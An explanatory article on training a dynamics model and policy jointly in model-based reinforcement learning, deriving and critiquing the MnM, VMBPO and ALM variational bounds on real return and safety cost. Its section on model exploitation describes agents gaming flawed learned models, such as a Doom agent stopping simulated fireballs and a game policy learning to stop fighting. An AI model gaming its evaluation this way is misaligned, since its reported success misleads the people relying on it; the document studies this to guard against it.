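# Training a dynamics model and a policy on one objective that bounds real return and cost

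## What problem is a joint model–policy objective meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a simulation of its environment, called a dynamics model, and practises in it. This saves real experience, which may be slow, expensive or dangerous to collect. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses the purest form, in which the agent updates its behaviour using only trajectories that the model generates.

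The usual approach trains the dynamics model to predict accurately and the policy to earn reward. A joint objective couples them, so that updates to each depend on the other. Whether this coupling is worth the effort depends on how badly separate training can fail, and on what can be guaranteed about a policy that has succeeded only in a model.

### Returns, costs and a small example

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s,a) for taking an action in a state, and the real dynamics p(s'|s,a), the probability that the next state is s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted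 sum

r(s₀,a₀) + γ·r(s₁,a₁) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 100 when γ is 0.99. J(π,p) is the expected return of policy π under the real dynamics p. The goal is to find a policy with high J(π,p) when p is unknown.

Safety adds a second discounted sum, the expected total C(π,p) of a cost c(s,a) that records harm or rule-breaking. This total must not exceed a limit, called the budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both return and cost under the true, unknown dynamics, so staying within budget in a model is not enough. The budget also limits only an average, so a policy can respect it and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement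 Learning* (2026) notes.

Consider an agent with a single decision to make. "Crossing" gives return 10 and cost 0 with probability 0.8, and return 2 and cost 1 with probability 0.2. "Detour" always gives return 8 and cost 0. The budget is 0.1. Crossing has an expected return of 8.4 and an expected cost of 0.2, so it earns more than the detour and breaks the budget. (An agent that may randomise can cross half the time, for a return of 8.2 and a cost of exactly 0.1.)

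### Training a model to predict

A dynamics model q(s'|s,a) is a learned distribution used in place of p. The usual way to fit it is maximum likelihood, which chooses the q that maximizes the sum of log q(s'|s,a) over a set of recorded transitions. For the crossing, the fitted probability of failure is the fraction of recorded crossings that failed.

Three pieces of mathematics recur in everything that follows.

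- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average of log p − log q over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero only when the two distributions agree.
- The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q assign to any one event.
- Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm, states that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs: log E[X] ≥ E[log X] for positive X.

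If a model assigns a successful crossing a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the KL divergence is about 0.044. The variational bound on return uses Jensen's inequality, by which the log of the expected return is at least the expected log of the return. For the crossing, the natural log of the true expected return is 2.13, and the expected log of the return is 1.98.

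The expected negative log-likelihood equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the real dynamics (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*). The choice of model doesn't affect the entropy, so maximum likelihood, given enough data, minimises the KL divergence averaged over the states and actions in the data.

### Why an accurate model can yield a bad policy

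Dann and colleagues point out that a model could be 99% accurate and still fail on a single crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. Limited capacity makes this worse. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts images. It may use its capacity on the background, since that reliably reduces the error, and leave little for the small moving object that matters for control. Conversely, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) note in *Mismatched No More* that a model with large errors can support an excellent policy, provided that the errors are in states the policy never visits.

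Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They compared the likelihood scores of 1,000 models of cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward a planner earned using each model. On data from expert trajectories, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. On data covering the whole state space, there was no clear trend. They then took one good model and adjusted only its last layer, searching for parameters that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. The good model and the bad one therefore could not be distinguished by likelihood score, although the search was designed to find a bad model and does not show that ordinary training produces one.

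Ordinary training can also go wrong because the policy disproportionately acts on model errors that make an action look better than it is. Suppose the agent has ten recorded crossings. With probability 0.38, at most one of them failed, in which case the fitted model estimates the cost of crossing at 0.1 or less and its return at 9.2 or more. The agent then crosses, at a true cost of twice the budget. This happens even though the model's estimate for crossing is unbiased, meaning that it is exactly right when averaged over all possible sets of ten records. If the records instead make crossing look bad, the agent takes the detour and the error does no harm.

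A policy can score well in a learned model by relying on the model's errors, which is called model exploitation. In the classic case, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*) trained an agent inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom, where the task is to survive monsters' fireballs. In some runs the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or extinguished fireballs as they formed. With the model's randomness set low, the agent survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, compared with 210 for a random policy.

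Exploitation can also be much harder to spot. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) trained a policy inside a learned model of a ten-hero battle game and tested it regularly in the real game. In early runs, real wins rose to about 30 in 60 games, then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates. No quantity measured inside the model tracked the collapse, and in-model reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. The policy was learning to stop fighting because the model gave too much reward for safe play. The model predicted the right number of tower falls, the events that decide the game, on its training data, but predicted 1.79 times too many on the policy's own games.

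*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable when one policy has strictly higher expected return than another under the model but strictly lower expected return under the real dynamics. For finite sets of states and actions, the paper proves that on any sufficiently rich set of policies, a model either ranks all the policies exactly as the real dynamics do or strictly reverses some pair, unless expected return is constant across the set under the model or in reality. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies does not remove the problem. However, the theorem does not address the size of the reversal, and a tiny one may not matter. Exploitation is also not always visible in practice. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planner's predicted and actual returns stayed close when it had to swing up a jointed pendulum, probably because it looked only a few steps ahead and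 replanned at every step.

### What return in the model guarantees

A policy's return in the learned model, J(π,q), can lie above or below its real return, J(π,p), by any amount the rewards allow. Eysenbach and colleagues stress that J(π,q), which most model-based methods maximise, is therefore not a lower bound on real return. An objective that provides such a bound must also account for the model's error.

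The basic result of this type is the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between p(·|s,a) and q(·|s,a) over all states and actions. Then for every policy π,

|J(π,p) − J(π,q)| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because the model can err at every step, the other because a single wrong step can lose all the reward that would have followed. Rearranged, the lemma gives a lower bound on return, since J(π,p) is at least J(π,q) minus the error term. With a cost between 0 and 1 in place of the reward, it gives an upper bound on cost, since C(π,p) is at most C(π,q) plus the same term. In the one-step version, the error is at most δ times the range of outcomes. A model that puts the chance of a successful crossing at 0.9 has δ = 0.1, so its predictions can be off by up to 0.8 for return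 and 0.1 for cost. Its errors are that large here. It predicts a return of 9.2 and a cost of 0.1 when the true values are 8.4 and 0.2, so the same mistake inflates the return and hides the fact that the cost exceeds the budget.

Over long horizons the bound is very weak. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted error is 99, when the highest possible return is 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace part of the slack to the standard proof, which keeps adding misplaced probability at each step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. Their corrected bound is

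1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)),

which comes to about 50 in the same case. They also construct a pair of processes that attains it, so better algebra alone cannot improve on it. Typical errors are far smaller than the worst case. Timor and colleagues tested a relative of the lemma for smooth, deterministic dynamics on 525 synthetic problems; it held in all of them, and at the median it overstated the true error about 65 times.

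A more awkward difficulty is that the agent cannot compute δ from data, because δ is a maximum over all states and actions, including those the data does not cover. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model usually cannot be accurate everywhere and often does not need to be. A robot learning to walk, for example, does not need an accurate model of every way it could fall.

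Other versions of the lemma replace the maximum with an average. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the total variation distance over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) cites another version, which measures the model's error on data from an earlier policy and adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from it. In both versions, the error term changes whenever the policy does. A model fitted first may therefore lose the accuracy that the guarantee relied on as the policy improves, which is the best argument for training the two together.

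### Three kinds of joint objective

Wei and colleagues group the remedies for objective mismatch by technique. For questions about bounds, grouping them by how the model's objective relates to the policy's is more useful.

The model and the policy can share one objective. Eysenbach and colleagues train both to maximise a lower bound on the logarithm of real expected return. The bound rewards trajectories with high return and penalises those on which the model's predictions differ from the real dynamics. An update that raises the bound counts as progress whether it changes the model or the policy, and the model that maximises the bound need not be the most accurate one.

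The model and the policy can have different but interdependent objectives. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' scheme, the policy maximises its return in the model, while the model minimises its prediction error on the states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment, so each objective depends on the other part's choices. This arrangement is not sharply distinct from ordinary practice, since any method that keeps retraining its model on the current policy's data has some of the same coupling. Kieto's eventual remedy was partly of this sort.

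The model and the policy can also be set against each other. Here the method keeps an uncertainty set, which contains all the dynamics models it treats as consistent with the data, and evaluates each policy under the model in the set that gives the worst result. If the set contains the real dynamics, the estimated return cannot exceed the policy's real return. Suppose the data leave the chance of a successful crossing somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9. The pessimistic model uses 0.7, which gives crossing a return of 7.6 and a cost of 0.3, so the detour has both a higher return and a lower cost. Dann and colleagues reverse the roles. An adversarial policy searches for the largest gap between value in the model and value in reality, and the model trains to close it.

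## How does a variational bound on return train the model and the policy together?

A latent-variable model explains data by hidden causes. It calculates the probability of the data by averaging, over all possible causes, the probability that each would have produced the data. This average is usually too hard to compute, so variational methods maximise a lower bound on its logarithm instead. Eysenbach and colleagues apply this technique to model-based reinforcement learning in a method called MnM ("Mismatched No More"). The hidden cause is the trajectory, the observed fact is that the agent solved its task, and a trajectory's return stands in for the probability that it solves the task. Maximising the resulting bound trains the dynamics model and the policy together.

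### Deriving the bound

For any policy π, p(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ when π acts in the real environment, and q(τ) is its probability when π acts in the learned model. Each is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the dynamics' probability for each next state. The return R(τ) must be positive because the derivation takes its logarithm.

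The real expected return is an average over p(τ), and the agent can sample from p(τ) only by acting in the real environment. Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) turns it into an average over the model's trajectories:

E_p[R(τ)] = E_q[R(τ)·p(τ)/q(τ)].

Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives

log E_p[R(τ)] ≥ E_q[log R(τ) + log p(τ) − log q(τ)].

The policy and the distribution of starting states are the same in p(τ) and q(τ), so they cancel in log p(τ) − log q(τ). This leaves a sum over time steps of log p(s'|s,a) − log q(s'|s,a), the log-ratio penalty.

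Murphy presents the bound in this form, with R(τ) as the probability that the trajectory is optimal. A return can exceed 1, so it isn't a true probability, but dividing every return by the largest possible return would only shift both sides of the inequality by the same constant.

This version is awkward for a learning algorithm. The logarithm of a sum of rewards does not split into one reward per step, and on an endless trajectory the penalties pile up without any discount. Eysenbach and colleagues remove both problems with a fictitious stopping time. Suppose that a trajectory stops at step H with probability (1−γ)γᴴ. The expected reward at the stopping step, divided by 1−γ, is then exactly the expected discounted return. Applying Jensen's inequality to the average over H, and again to the average over trajectories, moves the logarithm onto individual rewards. The penalty at step t counts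 only if the trajectory lasts that long, which happens with probability γᵗ. The result is

log J(π,p) ≥ L(π,q) = E_q[r̃₀ + γ·r̃₁ + γ²·r̃₂ + …],

where the augmented reward for a transition from s to s' under action a is

r̃ = (1−γ)·log r(s,a) + log p(s'|s,a) − log q(s'|s,a) − (1−γ)·log(1−γ).

The inequality holds for every policy and every model, however inaccurate. Because L is an expected discounted sum of per-step quantities in the model, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise it by treating r̃ as the reward.

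### What the augmented reward does

The first term in r̃ rewards the agent for doing the task, with diminishing returns, since doubling the task reward adds the same amount whether that reward was small or large. The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect what the agent learns, but it tightens the bound on the log return by adding −log(1−γ), which is positive, over a whole trajectory.

The log-ratio penalty keeps the model close to the real dynamics. It can raise the objective on a single transition if the model gives that transition too little probability. Averaged over the model's own predictions, though, it equals minus the KL divergence from q to p, so it can only lower the objective. Maximum likelihood minimises the divergence from p to q instead, which is infinite if the model rules out something that really happens. The log-ratio penalty is infinite only if the model predicts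 something that cannot happen. For the crossing from the previous section, where success has probability 0.8, a model that rules out failure has the worst possible likelihood score, but the penalty only multiplies the bound by 0.8. A model trained on this bound can therefore leave out bad outcomes with a finite penalty, but it can't predict good outcomes that are impossible.

Small errors still accumulate. If the KL divergence from q to p is 0.01 at every step and γ is 0.99, the penalties add up to 1, which multiplies the bound on return by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. But the penalty is an average over the trajectories that the policy produces in the model, while the simulation lemma uses the largest error anywhere.

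The crossing example shows why the model should depart from the true dynamics. The agent makes only one decision, so the trajectory form of the bound applies directly. If the model is exactly right, the bound for crossing is exp(1.98), about 7.25. The detour always returns 8, so its bound is also 8. The agent therefore takes the detour, even though crossing returns 8.4 on average. The logarithm makes the agent risk-averse. With an exact model, it would not cross until the chance of success reached 0.86, although crossing has the higher average return above 0.75.

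When the model is also trained to maximise the bound, it raises the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.952 and lowers that of failure from 0.2 to 0.048. The bound rises to exactly 8.4 and now correctly ranks crossing above the detour. The model's forecasts are poor, however. It predicts a return of 9.62 and an expected cost of 0.048, which is within the budget of 0.1, when the true cost is 0.2. The bound on return still holds because the penalty fully cancels the model's optimism. In this example, the joint objective therefore ranks the two actions correctly because the model overestimates the chance of success.

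### Estimating the penalty with a classifier

The agent doesn't know p(s'|s,a), so it cannot compute the penalty. MnM estimates the penalty with a classifier network, C(s,a,s'), that learns to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. The two transitions in each training pair start from the same real state and action, but one ends in the next state that really followed and the other ends in a next state drawn from the model.

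A classifier is Bayes-optimal if it outputs the true probability that a transition is real. With equal numbers of both kinds, that probability is p/(p+q), and so

log C − log(1−C) = log p(s'|s,a) − log q(s'|s,a).

Suppose a crossing succeeds with probability 0.8 in the real environment, but the model gives success a probability of 0.9. The ideal classifier outputs 0.8/1.7, or 0.47, for a success and 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, for a failure. Failures get the higher score, meaning they look more real, because the model produces too few of them.

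Training goes round a loop:

1. The policy acts in the learned model, and the classifier's estimate of the penalty goes into the reward for each simulated transition.
2. The policy learns from these transitions by an actor-critic method, in which one network, the critic, estimates the long-run augmented reward of each action, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates.
3. The model and the classifier train on real data. For a recorded state and action, the model proposes next states and adjusts itself to raise V(s') + log C − log(1−C), where V(s') is the critic's estimate of what the policy will earn from s' onwards.
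4. From time to time, the policy collects more real transitions.

The model and the classifier together resemble a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce samples that a classifier cannot tell from real ones. MnM differs in its V(s') term, which also pulls the model's predictions towards states where the policy does well. The model is therefore adversarial only to the classifier and cooperates with the policy.

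Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the objective can stop being a lower bound when the classifier is not Bayes-optimal. For example, if the classifier outputs 0.5 for everything, the penalty is zero, the best model is one in which crossing always succeeds, and the "bound" is 10 when the true return is 8.4. The policy and the model both train to raise the same estimate, so they can end up relying on the classifier's mistakes, much as a policy in ordinary model-based RL relies on mistakes in its model. The classifier also needs real transitions to learn from, and it has few from regions the agent has rarely visited.

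The formulas in the main text differ from the bound in smaller ways. The estimate of the augmented reward omits the factor 1−γ on log r, and the model's objective omits a factor γ on V(s'). These omissions matter because the factors set the balance between reward and penalty. With γ = 0.9, leaving out 1−γ gives the log reward ten times the weight it has in the theorem. The appendix includes the factor 1−γ in the augmented reward. For robot tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues remove the penalty from the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration, so the guarantee no longer covers those experiments.

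### The tightened bound and its optimal model

The simple bound can be very loose even when the model is perfect. Suppose a deterministic task gives a reward of 0.001 per step for ten steps and 10 per step from then on, with γ = 0.9. The return is 34.9, but the bound is 0.25. The two applications of Jensen's inequality replace the average reward with an average of logarithms, and the ten low-reward steps have 65% of the weight in that average.

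Eysenbach and colleagues give a second bound in which the discount is learned too. It replaces the stopping probabilities (1−γ)γᵗ with a learned distribution over time steps, w(t), and adds the term log γᵗ − log w(t) to account for the change. In the example above, the best w puts almost all its weight on the steps with a reward of 10, and the bound then equals the return.

With stochastic dynamics, the model has to adapt too. The trajectory distribution that maximises the tightened bound is

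q*(τ) = p(τ)·R(τ)/E_p[R(τ)].

This is the real distribution reweighted by return, so if two trajectories are equally likely in reality and one has twice the return, the model makes that one twice as likely as the other. Substituting q* into the bound gives exactly log E_p[R(τ)], so the bound is tight. In the crossing example, q* gives the probabilities 0.952 and 0.048.

Because R(τ) is a sum, such a model may be non-Markovian, with predictions that depend on the whole history. If the agent reaches the crossing with nothing collected, the possible totals are 10 and 2, and the model raises the probability of success to 0.952. If it arrives with 100 already collected, the totals are 110 and 102. The relative difference is much smaller, so the model raises the probability only to 0.812. A dynamics model of the usual form q(s'|s,a) can't represent this dependence on past reward. Eysenbach and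 colleagues suggest models with memory, such as recurrent networks or transformers, but they had no algorithm for maximising the tightened bound.

The paper's main text presents q*(τ) as the optimum of the simple bound and refers to an appendix for the proof, but that proof covers only the tightened bound. The proof also lets the learned discount vary with the trajectory, although the lemma defines it as a function of time alone. This extra freedom is necessary in general, because the bound is not guaranteed to reach the true return when all trajectories share one discount and all stopping times share one trajectory distribution.

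*Simplifying Model-Based RL* (Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2022), a later extension of MnM, closes the gap in a different way. Its discount depends only on the stopping time H, but its model may differ for each H. The optimal model for a given H weights the real probability of each trajectory by the reward at step H, and the optimal discount is proportional to γᴴ times the expected reward at that step. Both solutions describe the same joint distribution over trajectories and stopping times but split it differently between the model and the discount, and both are optimistic.

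What, then, is the best model for the simple bound? For a fixed policy, it is possible to solve for it one transition at a time:

q(s'|s,a) ∝ p(s'|s,a)·exp(γ·V(s')),

where V(s') is the expected discounted sum of augmented rewards from s'. This model is Markovian, and it is still optimistic, since it favours next states from which the policy does well. The paper's qualitative claim about the simple bound is therefore right, although its formula belongs to the tightened one.

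### Earlier inference methods and VMBPO

MnM belongs to a line of work that treats control as probabilistic inference. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) sets out the standard version. It gives each time step a yes-or-no variable for whether that step was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(r(s,a)). This requires rewards to be negative or zero, which can be arranged by shifting them by a constant. The agent then infers which actions are likely, given that every step was optimal. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) describes the exponential as a seemingly arbitrary choice that became standard because it is mathematically convenient. With deterministic dynamics, the exponential leads to a well-behaved objective, which is reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random.

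With stochastic dynamics, the same calculation goes wrong. Given that everything turned out well, lucky transitions become likelier, and the value of an action becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E_p[exp(V(s'))].

One excellent outcome can dominate this average, even if most others are terrible. Levine explains that the calculation in effect gives the agent some control over the dynamics, so that it can avoid the bad outcomes of a risky action. He corrects this by freezing the dynamics, so that q = p and only the policy adapts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same correction and calls the optimism an artefact of exact inference.

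Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, left the dynamics free instead. Their method, VMBPO, is the closest predecessor of MnM and also trains the model and the policy on one objective. It starts from the exponential of the return:

log E_p[exp(η·R(τ))] ≥ E_q[η·R(τ)] − KL(q‖p).

Here η > 0 sets how heavily the exponential weights high returns, and KL(q‖p) is the divergence from the model's trajectory distribution to the real one. That divergence also includes any difference between the policy acting in the model and a baseline policy.

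VMBPO alternates between two stages, as in expectation maximisation. In the first, it holds the baseline policy fixed and searches for the model and accompanying policy that maximise the variational bound. The best model is proportional to p(s'|s,a)·exp(V(s')), where p is the real dynamics. VMBPO approximates it by weighted maximum likelihood, giving more weight to recorded transitions that turned out better than the critic expected. A separate network estimates the log ratio of the learned model q to p. In the second stage, VMBPO moves the baseline policy towards the new one, using only data from the model. The full algorithm needs eight neural networks.

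Chow and colleagues correctly call their objective a lower bound, but the quantity it bounds is the log of the expected exponentiated return. By Jensen's inequality, that quantity is itself at least η times the expected return. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore classify VMBPO as maximising an upper bound on return. For small η, the quantity divided by η is approximately

expected return + (η/2)·(variance of the return),

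so a policy can gain by being erratic.

The description "upper bound" applies at the optimal model but not at every model. The table gives both objectives for the crossing, whose true expected return is 8.4. To put them on the scale of returns, the table shows VMBPO's objective divided by η, with η = 0.5, and the exponential of MnM's bound.

| Model's probability of success | Return in the model | MnM | VMBPO |
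|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 3.58 | 5.55 |
| 0.8 (the real value) | 8.40 | 7.25 | 8.40 |
| 0.9 | 9.20 | 8.21 | 9.13 |
| 0.952 | 9.62 | 8.40 | 9.42 |
| 0.995 | 9.96 | 8.12 | 9.56 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 9.55 |

MnM's value never exceeds 8.4, which it reaches at the optimal model. VMBPO's value is below the true return when the model is too pessimistic and equals it when the model is exact. Training continues past the exact model because a more optimistic one scores higher, up to a maximum of about 9.56.

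The overestimate skews the choice between actions because it raises the value of uncertain outcomes but not guaranteed ones such as the detour, which VMBPO values at exactly 8. With η = 0.5, VMBPO would choose the crossing until its chance of success fell below 0.36, even though the detour has the higher expected return whenever that chance is below 0.75. Lowering η reduces the bias but also gives reward less weight relative to the divergence.

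VMBPO still did well on standard benchmarks. Chow and colleagues compared it with five earlier methods on six simulated control tasks, using each method's best settings, and it had the highest mean return on four. Some of the margins were small. On a walking task, VMBPO averaged 3,592 and MBPO, a widely used method with a likelihood-trained model, averaged 3,575, with standard deviations of roughly 1,070 and 820. On HalfCheetah, a running task, another likelihood-trained method, PETS, had a higher mean than either. HalfCheetah has deterministic dynamics, so a bias towards lucky transitions has little effect there. Comparing the two objectives fairly requires an environment with real randomness.

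### Tests on small problems

Eysenbach and colleagues ran such tests on problems small enough for exact calculation. The main test uses a 10×10 grid with obstacles, which the agent crosses from the top-left corner to a goal. Half the time, the agent moves at random instead of taking the action it chose. The reward is 0.001 per step and 10 at the goal, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from until it finds the goal.

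MnM solved this task faster than VMBPO. It was also faster than Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each action, even though Q-learning had a perfect model. The likely explanation is that MnM's model is optimistic. Its random moves drift towards the goal, so the simulated agent reaches the goal more often and learns its value sooner. Eysenbach and colleagues measured every policy's performance under the real dynamics. In this experiment MnM's model came from a formula that combines the true dynamics with the current value estimates, so the result shows what the objective can do when the model doesn't have to be learned from data. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) deliberately adds a similar effect to DreamerV3, a leading model-based agent, through a loss that makes imagined transitions likelier when they lead to better returns than expected.

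Eysenbach and colleagues tested whether a model that MnM had biased towards one goal was still useful for others. They used this optimistic model to train Q-learning agents for three new goal positions. For two of them, agents trained in the model did about as well as agents trained in the true dynamics. For the third, a hard task with a route similar to the original one, only the agent trained in the model succeeded. The bias did no visible harm in these tests, but they covered only three goals on one grid.

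On the noisy grid, removing the logarithm from the augmented reward sharply reduced performance. Removing the log-ratio penalty had little effect and may have helped slightly, which is unsurprising when the model comes from the true dynamics.

The penalty helped in another experiment, on a 15×15 grid with deterministic moves. The model had too little capacity to represent the obstacles accurately, because it had to make the same predictions for all nine cells in each 3×3 block and the obstacles were smaller than a block. Near an obstacle, it averaged open cells with blocked ones and predicted that the agent had some chance of walking through the wall. The penalty made the augmented reward much lower in those places, so the agent went around the obstacle and reached the goal, whereas an agent trained without the penalty tried to go through the wall and never got there. The model gave positive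 probability to impossible moves, for which the penalty is infinite, so Eysenbach and colleagues smoothed the classifier's outputs to keep the penalty finite. Replacing an infinite penalty with a finite one makes training possible, but the objective is then no longer strictly a lower bound.

A three-state problem tests how the two methods handle risk. The state on the right gives slightly more reward than the state on the left, but a "wind" blows the agent out of it half the time, so going left has a higher average return. MnM learned to go left, while VMBPO learned to go right and got lower, more variable returns, as expected from the variance term.

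Eysenbach and colleagues also plotted both objectives against the true return on the 10×10 grid, this time with a reward of 1 per step and 10 at the goal. They used value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state, to avoid errors from neural networks. MnM's objective stayed below the log of the true expected return throughout, while VMBPO's overestimated the return. They present the plot as a check of the theorem for the simple bound, but MnM's curve shows the tightened bound with its learned discount. The model was still Markovian, so they did not expect the curve to meet the true value. Even without neural networks, the value-iteration version of MnM diverged unless they averaged each new policy and model with the previous one.

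## How is the bound extended to learned representations?

MnM's dynamics model predicts the full next state, which is manageable on a grid. When the state is a camera image, most of the detail is irrelevant to what the agent should do. Wang, Gao and Shen (2026) argue in *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* that reconstructing all of this detail adds needless complexity and lets errors compound.

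The usual remedy is to predict a summary of the state instead. An encoder e(z|s) turns the state s into a short list of numbers z, called a representation or latent state. A latent-space model m(z'|z,a) then predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) distinguishes such models from observation-space models, which predict what the agent will see.

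A good representation is easy to predict and keeps the information the agent needs to choose actions. These aims conflict, since a representation that never changes is perfectly predictable but useless for choosing actions. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) compared agents that learned to predict observations with agents that learned to predict representations. They added between 16 and 256 dimensions of noise to simulated robots' observations, and as the noise grew, the agents that predicted observations deteriorated much faster. On 20 grid puzzles with clean observations and rare rewards, though, predicting observations worked better.

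### Aligned Latent Models

Most latent-space methods train the encoder, the model and the policy on three different objectives. Aligned Latent Models (ALM), a method by Ghugare and colleagues, trains all three on a single lower bound on return. The policy π(a|z) takes only the representation z as input.

The derivation again compares two distributions over trajectories, which now include representations as well as states and actions. In the real distribution, the encoder produces each representation from the state the agent has just reached. In the other, qᴷ, the encoder produces the first representation and the latent-space model produces the next K. The states in qᴷ still follow the real dynamics p, which the agent doesn't know. But p appears in both distributions, so it cancels from their ratio, leaving a comparison between the encoder and the latent-space model.

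The objective is

L(K) = E_q[r̃₀ + γ·r̃₁ + … + γᴷ⁻¹·r̃_K₋₁ + γᴷ·log Q(s_K,a_K)],

where the average is over qᴷ and the augmented reward is

r̃ = (1−γ)·log r(s,a) + log e(z'|s') − log m(z'|z,a).

Q(s,a) is the expected real return after taking action a in state s, multiplied by 1−γ. It stands in for everything after step K. The theorem states that, for every encoder, latent-space model, policy and K, with positive rewards,

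J(π,p) ≥ exp(L(K))/(1−γ).

The proof uses Jensen's inequality as MnM's does, with the fictitious stopping time cut off at K.

The agreement term, log e(z'|s') − log m(z'|z,a), replaces MnM's log-ratio penalty. For a given next state s', the term's average over the model's predictions is the negative KL divergence from m(·|z,a) to e(·|s'). The latent-space model can reduce this divergence by predicting more accurately, the encoder by discarding unpredictable details, and the policy by staying in states where predictions are reliable.

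With random dynamics, the agreement term is a heavier penalty than the one it replaces. For example, the crossing succeeds with probability 0.8. Suppose its outcome is the next state, there is no discounting, and the encoder outputs one of two codes, identifying the outcome correctly 90% of the time. The latent-space model must predict the code without access to the outcome, so it can't match the encoder in both cases. Even with the best model, the agreement term multiplies the bound by 0.74, which lowers it from 7.25 to 5.3. An encoder that gives both outcomes the same code avoids this penalty without reducing return, because no decision follows the crossing. If a decision did follow, hiding the outcome could reduce the agent's return.

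MnM's optimistic model raised its bound to 8.4. No latent-space model can do the same to this bound, because outcomes in qᴷ come from the real dynamics. Ghugare and colleagues derive a return-weighted distribution as the optimum, but it changes the probabilities of states as well as representations, so qᴷ generally can't represent it when the environment is random. They also describe MnM's bound as the special case in which the encoder copies the state and K is infinite. This is right for deterministic dynamics. With random dynamics, a copying encoder makes the penalty infinite whenever the model predicts an outcome other than the one that occurred, whereas MnM's penalty for an exact model is zero.

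### Choosing how far to predict

A larger K loosens the bound because each extra step replaces the log of an expected return with an average of logs and adds another agreement penalty. For the crossing, the bound at K = 0 uses the Q-value directly and equals the true expected return of 8.4, while at K = 1 it is at most 7.25.

This argument favours K = 0, which means using no model, but it assumes that the agent knows the true Q-values. In practice it estimates them by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. These estimates are biased and hard to learn, and the agent relies on them less when K is larger.

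The reduction is small at the settings that Ghugare and colleagues mainly use. With K = 3 and γ = 0.99, the terminal Q-value has 97% of the weight in the return part of the objective, and the three predicted rewards together have the other 3%. The Q-value's share would fall to half only at K = 69, and the latent-space model stayed accurate for about 20 steps on a simulated running task.

### The algorithm

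The agent acts in the real environment and stores each transition in a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Training then alternates between recorded and imagined sequences:

1. To train the encoder and the latent-space model, ALM samples K-step sequences from the buffer. It encodes the first state and runs the model forward using the recorded actions. Because the buffer also holds the states that followed, ALM can encode them and calculate the KL divergence directly. Both components then update to raise the predicted rewards and terminal Q-value, minus the divergences.
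2. To train the policy, ALM starts from a recorded state and lets the current policy choose the actions for K imagined steps. Nobody has observed where those actions would lead, so there is no next state to encode. A classifier that distinguishes encoded representations from predicted ones estimates the agreement term, as in MnM. The policy updates by following the gradient of the objective back through the latent-space model.
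3. The classifier trains as in MnM, but on representations instead of states. The networks that predict reward and Q-values learn from real transitions only.

In the first step, ALM compares predictions with the output of a target encoder, a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Ni and colleagues explain that an encoder that can adjust both the prediction and its target can improve their agreement by making all states look alike. For linear models, they prove that excluding the target from the gradient prevents this collapse. In simulated robot tasks, including the target in the gradient made representations less varied and lowered returns.

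Murphy presents ALM as an extension of MnM to images and other high-dimensional states, but the published experiments used no images. Their largest observation was 376 numbers describing a simulated humanoid, and the encoder reduced these to 50.

### Departures from the theorem

Ghugare and colleagues acknowledge that the objective they use in practice is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because it departs from the theory in two ways. They multiply the classifier's estimate by 0.1 instead of the 1 that the theory requires, because a weight of 1 slowed learning on some tasks. They also omit the logarithm from the rewards and Q-values.

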